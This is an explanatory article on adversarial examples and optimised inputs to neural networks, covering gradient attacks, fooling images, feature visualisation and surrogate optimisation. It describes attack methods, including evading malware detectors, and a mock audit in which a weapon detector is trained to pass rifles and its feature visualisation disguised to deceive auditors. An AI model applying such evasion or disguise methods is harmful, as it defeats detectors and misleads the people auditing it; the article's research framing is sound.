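# Adversarial inputs to neural networks: why behaviour becomes unreliable when inputs are optimised

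## What is an adversarial input, and how is one found?

An adversarial input is one that someone has found by searching for an input that makes a machine-learning system give a wrong answer or pushes one of its outputs to an extreme. The best-known examples are pictures. Lecture notes from MIT show a photograph of a pig that an image-recognition network labels an airliner after someone has added noise too faint for the human eye to notice. The noise looks random, but someone found it by searching for a change to the picture that would change the network's answer.

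Most of the evidence about adversarial inputs comes from image classifiers. A digital picture is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if it is grey and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class, such as cat, dog and truck. In a neural network, the function consists of many layers of simple arithmetic controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into confidences by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become confidences of about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The confidences always add up to 100 per cent, so an ordinary classifier cannot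 return "none of these", and a high confidence means only that one score is much higher than the others.

Three collections of labelled images come up often. MNIST holds 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 holds 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories, with 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 categories, usually used at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

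Training sets the network's weights. For each image in a labelled sample, a loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence and about 4.6 at 1 per cent. An optimiser calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole sample many times. The trained network has a low average loss on images like those in the sample.

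### Searching over inputs instead of weights

With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives how much a small increase in each pixel value would change the loss. Together, these numbers form the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest. An optimiser can also follow the gradient of something other than the loss, such as the score for "ostrich" or the activation of a single unit deep inside the network.

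People use the input gradient for two searches that are easily confused. In the first, they start with a normal image that the network classifies correctly and look for a change that makes the network misclassify it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, and the changed image is called an adversarial example. In the second, activation maximisation, they start from any image, often random noise, and change it to make some output as high as possible. The image can change by any amount as long as its pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

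The searches differ in how we can tell that the network is wrong. An adversarial example keeps the original's label. If the original showed a ship and the change is too small to matter, the altered picture still shows a ship, and any other answer is an error. An image produced by activation maximisation has no original, so a person has to look at it and judge whether it matches the label the network confidently assigns.

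*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks that aim for any wrong answer from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer. An attacker trying to evade a malware detector, for example, may only care about getting a malicious program classified as harmless.

### How large a change counts as small

An attacker's budget limits the size of the change to the input, δ, which is a list with one entry per input number. That size can be measured in different ways. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value change, but none by much. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker can change many pixel values slightly or a few by more.

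The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each number move by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3 per cent of the range. Moving all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets one number move by half the range if the others stay the same, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

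These budgets are chosen so that no change within them should alter what the picture shows, so their size depends on the pictures. For MNIST the customary ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, nearly ten times larger, and people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

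Few people claim that such budgets describe real attackers. Carlini and colleagues call them highly limited, but keep them because they are well defined and because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors almost always catch changes of that size. This objection matters much less for explaining why the network's answer changes, when a person still sees a ship in the altered picture, than for guarding a deployed system.

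### Projected gradient ascent

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient ascent. Most papers call it projected gradient descent (PGD) because they describe it as descending on the negative of the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image x, plus a random change that lies within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, holding the weights fixed.
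3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image, and Π the projection. Take a pixel value that starts at 100 on the scale of 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient favours brightening it each time. It goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and there it stays unless the sign of the gradient flips. Every other number in the image makes its own journey at the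 same time.

Mądry and colleagues used the step of 2 and budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, with 7 rounds while training a network and 20 for their hardest test of it. Computing has become cheaper since, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, runs 100 rounds with the same step and budget. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes only one full-sized step. Mądry and colleagues tried it on an MNIST network that classified 99.2 per cent of normal test digits correctly, and at a budget of 0.3 it cut that figure to 6.4 per cent.

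The search may not reach the worst input in the budget. The loss has many separate local maxima, and a search that only moves uphill stops at one near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues took a handful of images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The maxima were far apart, but their loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that more searching of the same kind would gain little on those networks. They acknowledge that gradients could miss an isolated higher maximum, and they tested only a few networks.

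### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share it classifies correctly under every possible change within the budget. The budget also allows no change at all, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can measure exact robust accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every allowed change, on a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard for these budgets even when the network has a single layer, which means that no known method avoids an explosion in running time as the problem grows. Researchers instead run the strongest attack they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The attack may have missed a change that would fool the network,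 so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose designers had reported 52.4 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, lowered that figure to 18.5 per cent, and restarting one attack from the suite 30 times lowered it to 7.4 per cent.

A verifier, a program that analyses the network's arithmetic, can sometimes prove that no change within the budget alters the answer for a given image. The share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, it never exceeds the accuracy measured by attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, often nearer the attack figure, because verifiers tend to underestimate the robustness of networks that were not trained for verification.

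The most robust CIFAR-10 network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6 per cent clean accuracy and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255. Even with specialised training, the attacks change the answer on nearly a fifth of all test images. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of robustness a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

All of these measurements assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has a complete copy of the network, including its weights. Without it, an attacker cannot compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as knowing the type of network but not its weights. Testers prefer the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues also justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which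 a defender should assume that the design will leak and keep secret only things that are easy to replace, such as keys. A network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

Black-box attackers know more than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, observe that anyone attacking an animal recogniser knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker can collect similar pictures, train a substitute network on them, use full knowledge of that network to find adversarial inputs, and try those inputs on the real target.

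### Spam, malware and ostriches

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial inputs to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters that added up a weight for each word in a message. Lowd and Meek studied such filters soon after. A few well-chosen changes to the wording could get a spam email past these filters while leaving it readable.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) introduced gradients to these attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which targeted both simpler classifiers and neural networks. As in the method above, their attack follows the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the input, and projects the input back whenever it moves beyond a maximum distance from the original. In one illustration, they altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7, although it barely resembled a 7. Their main test was on malware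 in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file's structure, and since removing a keyword can corrupt the file, the attack could only add them. Adding between five and ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did only slightly worse after training a substitute on 100 files.

The neural networks in that study resisted the plain search better because their output was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was too small to guide the search. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the search towards regions where legitimate files were common, and the search began to succeed.

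In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) extended the subject to large image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced it, rather than fixing a budget and maximising the error. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for MNIST networks, for the ImageNet network AlexNet, and for a network of about a billion weights that had learned from YouTube images. In one figure, AlexNet labels a whole column of ordinary-looking photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

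Two further results were hard to explain as ordinary fragility. Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left 51 per cent of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also partly carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. When they enlarged the adversarial changes made for a network trained on one half to a strength of 0.1, the changed images caused errors 43 per cent of the time in a network trained on the other half, against under 3 per cent for random noise of equal strength. At their original, smaller size, the same changes caused errors only 5.9 per cent of the time.

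Szegedy and colleagues could not explain how a network that does so well on new images could also make an error on an input very close to practically every one of them. They guessed that these inputs are extremely rare yet spread everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals, but said they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

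## What does a network do with an image optimised from noise?

Activation maximisation, the search that puts no limit on how far the image may change, resembles an older method in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat in the 1950s while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain angle. With a neural network, researchers don't have to guess which pictures to try, because the input gradient shows how to change the image to make a unit respond more strongly.

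The search runs in rounds, like projected gradient ascent, but it follows the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, a, instead of the loss, and it never pulls the image back towards an original. It stops when the activation is high enough or the steps run out. One round is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · ∇ₓ a(θ, xₜ)

In one example from the 2019 survey, the chosen unit is the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The search starts from a random image and ends with a fine-grained pattern. The network classifies this pattern as a bell pepper, but no person would see one in it.

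The result depends slightly on which number the search maximises. Raising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. Many researchers therefore maximise the softmax confidence, which depends on how far the target class's score is ahead of the others. If the other 999 ImageNet scores are equal, the confidence reaches 99.99 per cent once the target's score is about 16 points ahead, whatever the picture looks like.

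### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had hoped searches like this would produce recognisable pictures of each class. Most of the results were unrecognisable, and they called these fooling images. They used AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small network with an error rate of 0.94 per cent on MNIST.

Most of the searches used no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for every class. At each step it copied one of these images, altered the copy at random and ran the network on it. The copy then replaced the stored image for any class where it scored higher. This requires only the network's outputs, so a black-box attacker could do it.

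*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* evolved images using two encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates independently, which gives something like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network calculates each pixel's colour from its position, and evolution changes that network. One change affects many pixels at once, so the images have stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs. The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed images of objects by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first label for these images was often related to the one the breeder had given.

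On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99 per cent for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs is 60.3 per cent, or 86.7 per cent on those it classifies correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise. This reached 99.99 per cent confidence and produced a third kind of mostly unrecognisable image.

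The patterned images often contain features that explain the network's label, at least to someone who knows what the label is. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some copies of a repeated motif, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had been raising it. They infer that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall shape of objects. An image only needs the features that distinguish a class from the others to be labelled as that class.

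Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's leading explanation for a network's confidence in unrecognisable images is that a classifier learns only the probability of a label given an image. It divides the whole space of images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "baseball" may be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. A model that also learned how probable the image itself is could lower its confidence when the image is very improbable. In 2015 no such model could handle images as large as ImageNet's, so they could not test this.

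### Newer networks and image-text models

The direct encoding did poorly on ImageNet because the search was too short. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet with the original settings and got a median confidence of 25.89 per cent, close to the 2015 figure. With about six times as many tries per class, the median rose to 99.91 per cent. They ran the same searches on two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the design that most language models also use, and it was the easiest of the three to fool with independently mutating pixels.

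They also found that a much simpler search works. SPOOF starts from a black image, sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random number, keeps the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. The median confidence was 96.85 per cent on AlexNet, 98.02 per cent on ResNet-50 and 99.61 per cent on ViT-B/16, with less than 4 per cent of the image altered. The finished images are nearly black, with scattered coloured dots.

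Image encoders have the same problem, though they have no fixed list of classes. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Embeddings are compared by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Encoders of the CLIP type learn from captioned pictures to place a picture and its caption in similar directions. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-value-at-a-time search to a white image and tried to match it to each of 1,000 captions of the form "a photo of a …". For OpenCLIP, 94.1 per cent of the finished images were closer to their intended caption than to any of the other 999, after changes to about 0.29 per cent of the values in each image, or some 440 numbers. The finished images had an average cosine of 0.331 with their intended captions, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of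 the right class.

The result does not depend on language, since it also holds for DINOv3, which learns from images alone. There the target was the average embedding of 50 real photographs of a class, and after the search the intended class ranked first in 85.8 per cent of cases. Random dots did not have this effect, and images made for one encoder carried over only weakly to the other. If you gradually blend a dotted image into a real photograph of the same class, the match often drops sharply and recovers only near the photograph. So the dotted image does not get its high score by being a faint version of the photograph.

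### Transfer between networks, and retraining

Fooling images made for one network sometimes fool another. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images against one network and tested them on a second with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On average the two networks gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the ImageNet images and 46.0 per cent of the MNIST ones. Both were at least 99 per cent confident in that label for only 6.1 per cent of the ImageNet images and 27.3 per cent of the MNIST ones. Between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, agreement fell to around a fifth, still far above the one in 1,000 expected from guessing. Part of what the search exploits is therefore common to networks trained on the same pictures, and part is specific to the network under attack. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, it still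 found images with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Teaching networks to treat fooling images as a separate class did not protect them against new ones in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on MNIST. They added 6,000 patterned images to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved new fooling images against it and added 1,000 of those, then repeated this until they had 15 networks. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images varied between 72.5 and nearly 100 per cent, with no lasting decline, and was 99.15 per cent for the last network.

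Retraining gave a different result on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new network. When they evolved images against it, the median confidence was 11.7 per cent, down from 88.1 per cent for the original network. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. But the network had largely learned to recognise a style, and it put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the fooling class even though people can recognise them. The researchers also measured the drop with the same kind of search that had produced the training images, and at a fixed effort, which the later AlexNet results suggest can make a network look safer than it is.

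Gupta, Adami and Dolson tried a version of the remedy that needs less computation. They added about 10,000 fooling images of the matching kind as a new class and retrained only the last layer of each network. The table gives the networks' median confidence on new fooling images, in per cent, before and after retraining.

| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved independent pixels | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
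| AlexNet | 90.81 → 83.97 | 99.91 → 99.72 | 96.85 → 97.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 98.02 → 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 → 75.42 | 99.49 → 99.95 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

Only one of the nine combinations improved much. SPOOF had three times as many tries after retraining as before, so its column shows that the defence slows the search but does not stop it. Retraining the last layer is a weaker treatment than retraining the whole network, and these figures do not overturn the 2015 ImageNet result.

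### What makes an optimised image recognisable

People also use activation maximisation to study networks, usually under the name feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses it to show how GoogLeNet builds up its treatment of images over many layers. Noise is useless for this purpose, so researchers restrict the search. The general form is

x* = argmaxₓ ( a(x) − R(x) )

where R is a penalty on images that look unnatural.

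The simplest penalties favour smoothness. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a grainy image gets a larger penalty than a smooth one. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that excite the unit wherever they fall over those that work only when every pixel is exactly in place.

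Frequency-based methods adjust the strengths of a set of waves, from broad to fine, that add up to the image, rather than adjusting its pixels directly. Scaling these waves can steer the optimiser towards broad shapes. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use a related method. They build a 224 by 224 image as the sum of many layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to a layer at full resolution, and optimise all the layers at once. Changing one number in a coarse layer changes a large patch of the picture. They apply this to CLIP encoders, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise, and after 100 steps the prompt "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" gives a recognisable volcano. Optimising pixels directly gives noise. Without the layers, using shifts, noise and an average over three encoders gives some structure but no coherent picture.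 They needed both the layers and the random changes, and they acknowledge that they have no full theory of why the method works. They also had to steer the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the optimiser from writing the prompt's meaning into the picture as text.

The strongest constraint is a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures from a short list of numbers. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns 4,096 numbers into an image resembling ImageNet photographs. The optimiser searches over those numbers, so it can find only images the generator can produce. The results have natural colours and realistic overall shapes.

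Some of the recognisable content in an optimised image may come from the constraints on the search rather than from the network under study. Smoothness penalties and resolution layers contain no information about volcanoes or peppers, so if a volcano appears when only these are used, the network must have supplied it. Under these constraints, a search for "bell pepper" tends to give several pieces of shiny green skin scattered over the picture. Using a generator trained on photographs gives much more coherent images, but the generator has itself learned how whole objects look. The network may have learned whole peppers or only their skin, and we can't tell which from the picture. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue more generally, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, that once researchers add assumptions about what looks natural, it becomes hard to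 separate the effect of those assumptions from the network's.

Constraints on the image also lower the confidence that optimisation reaches. In the 2015 experiments, gradient ascent without a penalty reached 99.99 per cent confidence. A mild penalty on extreme pixel values lowered the average to 98.6 per cent, and under heavier blurring many classes never reached 99 per cent. The recognisable picture is therefore one of many that the network assigns to the class, and usually not the one with the highest score.

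### Networks that need no constraint

Engstrom and colleagues applied the constraint during training instead of during the image search. They compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that an attacker has altered within a small ℓ2 distance of the originals. For each network, they maximised the activation of selected units in the layer just before the output. They started from various images, including noise, and used no smoothness penalty or random shifts.

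With the ordinary network, activations rose easily, but the optimised images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. With the adversarially trained network, recognisable features appeared, and optimising for the same unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. The real test photographs that activated each unit most strongly also showed that feature, so the feature was not an accident of the search.

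In a second experiment, they altered one photograph until the network's activations in that same layer matched those for another photograph. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the original, but with the adversarially trained network it came to look like the other photograph. Adversarial training had used only small changes to images, yet it also affected how the network responded to images far outside that range, including ones that started as noise.

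The evidence that the images are recognisable is mostly example pictures that readers can judge for themselves, but it has held up for newer models. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from a grey image with slight noise and optimises it to match a text or a picture, within an ℓ2 distance of 100. For a 224 by 224 image, this limit allows every pixel value to change by a quarter of the brightness range. Encoders without adversarial training produce uninterpretable images in this test.

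An image optimised from noise using an adversarially trained network is better evidence about that network, because nothing else shaped the image. It provides little evidence about an ordinary network, which has learned different features.

### Changing the picture and keeping the behaviour

If training does little to settle how a network responds to optimised images, it should be possible to change that response without changing anything else. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this in two ways. In the first, they added a few units to GoogLeNet, including a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. An output unit for feathers works as usual on photographs, but on synthetic images the added units replace its output with that of a doughnut unit, so anyone who visualises the feather unit sees doughnuts. They could make every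 output unit show the wrong picture, or the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

The second way needs no classifier, because optimised images usually excite units far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay silent at the activation levels photographs produce and take over at higher ones. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units in one layer then gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

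Extra units are easy to find for anyone who inspects the network's design. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed only the weights. They reshaped the unit's response along the route from the usual starting noise to a picture of their choice, so that it follows

φ(q) = C − (γ/2) · ‖qᵗ − q‖²

where q is the current image, qᵗ the chosen picture, and C and γ constants. This is a smooth hill with its peak at qᵗ. Its gradient is γ(qᵗ − q), which points straight at the chosen picture from anywhere on the route, and each step of size ε covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, about 35 per cent of the distance remains after ten steps. A second term in the training keeps the network's responses to real images as they were, and for this a sample of between 0.1 and 10 per cent of a large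 dataset was enough.

Researchers altered a ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" unit showed features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, such as its fur and eyes. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. In a mock audit, they deliberately trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then manipulated its internal feature for assault rifles. The feature's visualisation showed a penguin, but the feature still detected assault rifles as well as before. Manipulation worked better and reduced accuracy less in larger networks, which have more spare weights. An auditor can detect the manipulation by looking at the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly. For the rifle feature, these were largely the same before and after, and the top 100 contained no penguins.

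Because most networks have not been tampered with, Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations from an optimised "cat" image with those from photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised image was about as similar to photographs of other classes as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the optimised image differently from cat photographs in most layers, even though both activate the "cat" output.

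They also proved a limit on what can be learned from such images. Suppose you know a unit's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the unit's response to other inputs can guarantee better accuracy than always guessing the midpoint of those two values, because for any network there is another with the same extremes that behaves quite differently elsewhere. This is a worst case, and a typical trained network may be more orderly. But the manipulated networks show that the gap between a unit's extremes and its behaviour elsewhere is easy to exploit in practice. Training on photographs constrains a network's response to photographs but leaves a great deal of freedom in its response to other inputs, including all the images an optimiser passes through when it starts from noise.

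## Why does a maximiser find the places where a network is wrong?

Optimised inputs go wrong so reliably both because training leaves a network's response to unfamiliar inputs largely undetermined and because of how a maximiser selects inputs. If inputs were chosen without regard to the network's output, the network would overestimate and underestimate them about equally often. A maximiser keeps the inputs with the highest outputs, so it favours inputs that the network overestimates as well as inputs that are good.

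Write f(x) for the true quantity, such as the strength of a material, and f̂(x) for the network's estimate of it. Then

f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the error. Training usually makes the average of e(x)² small over the data, which says little about places where data are rare. Suppose the typical error is 0.1, so its square is 0.01, and in some region that holds one in a billion of the data the network is wrong by 100. That region adds only 0.00001 to the average squared error, far too little for training to correct. But a search for the largest f̂ will go straight there if the error is positive.

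An attacker who raises the loss on a labelled picture searches for error directly. Someone who maximises the network's estimate f̂ to find a strong material, or a picture of a bell pepper, wants a large true value f but also gets a large error e as a by-product.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. Someone picks the candidate with the highest estimate. With one candidate, the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate is 0. With ten it is about 1.5σ, with a thousand about 3.2σ, and with a million about 4.9σ. The average error over all the candidates is still zero. Decision analysts call the overestimate of the chosen candidate the optimiser's curse.

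In this example every candidate is equally good, so the curse causes only disappointment. If true quality also varies normally, with spread τ, on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's apparent advantage is real. When τ and σ are equal, the winner is on average half as far above average as it looks. Searching through more candidates still finds better ones, but the gains shrink.

Searching more candidates can make the result worse if errors are larger in some places than in others. Suppose there are two equally large groups of candidates, one close to the data with an error spread of 1 and one far from the data with an error spread of 3, and every far candidate is truly worse by 5. With ten candidates in each group, the best estimate is about 1.5 among the near ones and about −0.4 among the far ones, so a near candidate usually wins. With a hundred in each group, both best estimates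 are about 2.5. With a thousand, they are about 3.2 and 4.7, so the maximiser usually picks a far candidate, which is truly worse by 5.

These examples leave out correlated errors and gradients, which both matter in practice. Neighbouring inputs tend to have similar errors, so a million similar candidates count as far fewer than a million independent draws, which weakens the effect. Gradients strengthen it because they show, at every step, how to change all the input's numbers at once to raise the estimate. Random sampling needs a thousand times as many candidates to get from 3.2σ to 4.9σ, whereas following the gradient can reach overestimates that sampling would almost never find.

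### Why accuracy on average is not enough

For some problems, a learner can predict almost every value well and still have no guarantee of finding a good maximum. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs of this. One concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. With exact values, a simple greedy method always gets at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. Given only a reasonable number of sampled values, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best, however small, even though the samples are enough to predict the values of most choices accurately.

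A similar result holds for some convex functions, which have a single valley and are normally easy to minimise. When their values lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm working from a reasonable number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. In all these proofs, the location of the best point depends on a division of the input's dimensions that is barely visible in the samples. Mathematicians constructed these functions as worst cases, and real problems may be easier. But the proofs apply to every method, so a better network or optimiser would not help on these functions.

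Qian and colleagues also show what would be enough: accuracy at the points that the optimiser visits. For a convex function and projected gradient descent, they prove that the gap between the answer and the true minimum is at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

where G is the largest slope of the true function, D the width of the search region, T the number of steps, and ζ the largest error in the learned gradient along the route. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. The trouble is that the route depends on the learned function, so nobody can know in advance where it needs to be accurate. Their own practical method builds plausible routes from the existing data. They acknowledge that the theory only motivates this method, and that they have not verified that it meets the theory's conditions.

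### Optimising a design against a learned model

Engineers face this problem when testing a design is slow or expensive. They collect the results of past tests, train a surrogate model to predict a design's score, and search for the design with the highest prediction. This is called offline model-based optimisation if they cannot run new tests during the search. Fu and Levine (2021) warn in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a naive optimiser can easily exploit the surrogate and return adversarial inputs.

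Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, measured how well plain gradient ascent on a surrogate does across seven tasks:

- choosing the body proportions of two simulated robots, Ant and D'Kitty (60 and 56 numbers)
- setting the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, from only 3,200 examples
- choosing the 86 numbers that describe a superconductor, to raise the temperature at which it works
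- writing a DNA sequence of 8 letters that binds to a particular protein
- writing a DNA sequence of 50 letters that loads many ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines
- writing a protein sequence that glows brightly

Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers then looked up each design's true score. The table gives the median of the 128 scores, averaged over eight trials, for six of the tasks. On the glowing protein task, the best of the 128 designs scored 0.864 with either method, compared with 0.789 for the best design in the data.

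| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopping controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain gradient ascent usually produced something much worse than a design the engineers already had, but it did well on superconductors and DNA binding. So optimising a surrogate does not always fail, and these figures can't be used to predict when it will.

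The last column is Trabucco and colleagues' remedy. A conservative objective model is a surrogate that learns to give low scores to the designs an optimiser would find. During training, they repeatedly take designs from the data, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and use the results as examples of probable overestimates. The loss is

L = mean of (f̂(x) − y)² + α · ( mean of f̂(x₅₀) − mean of f̂(x₀) )

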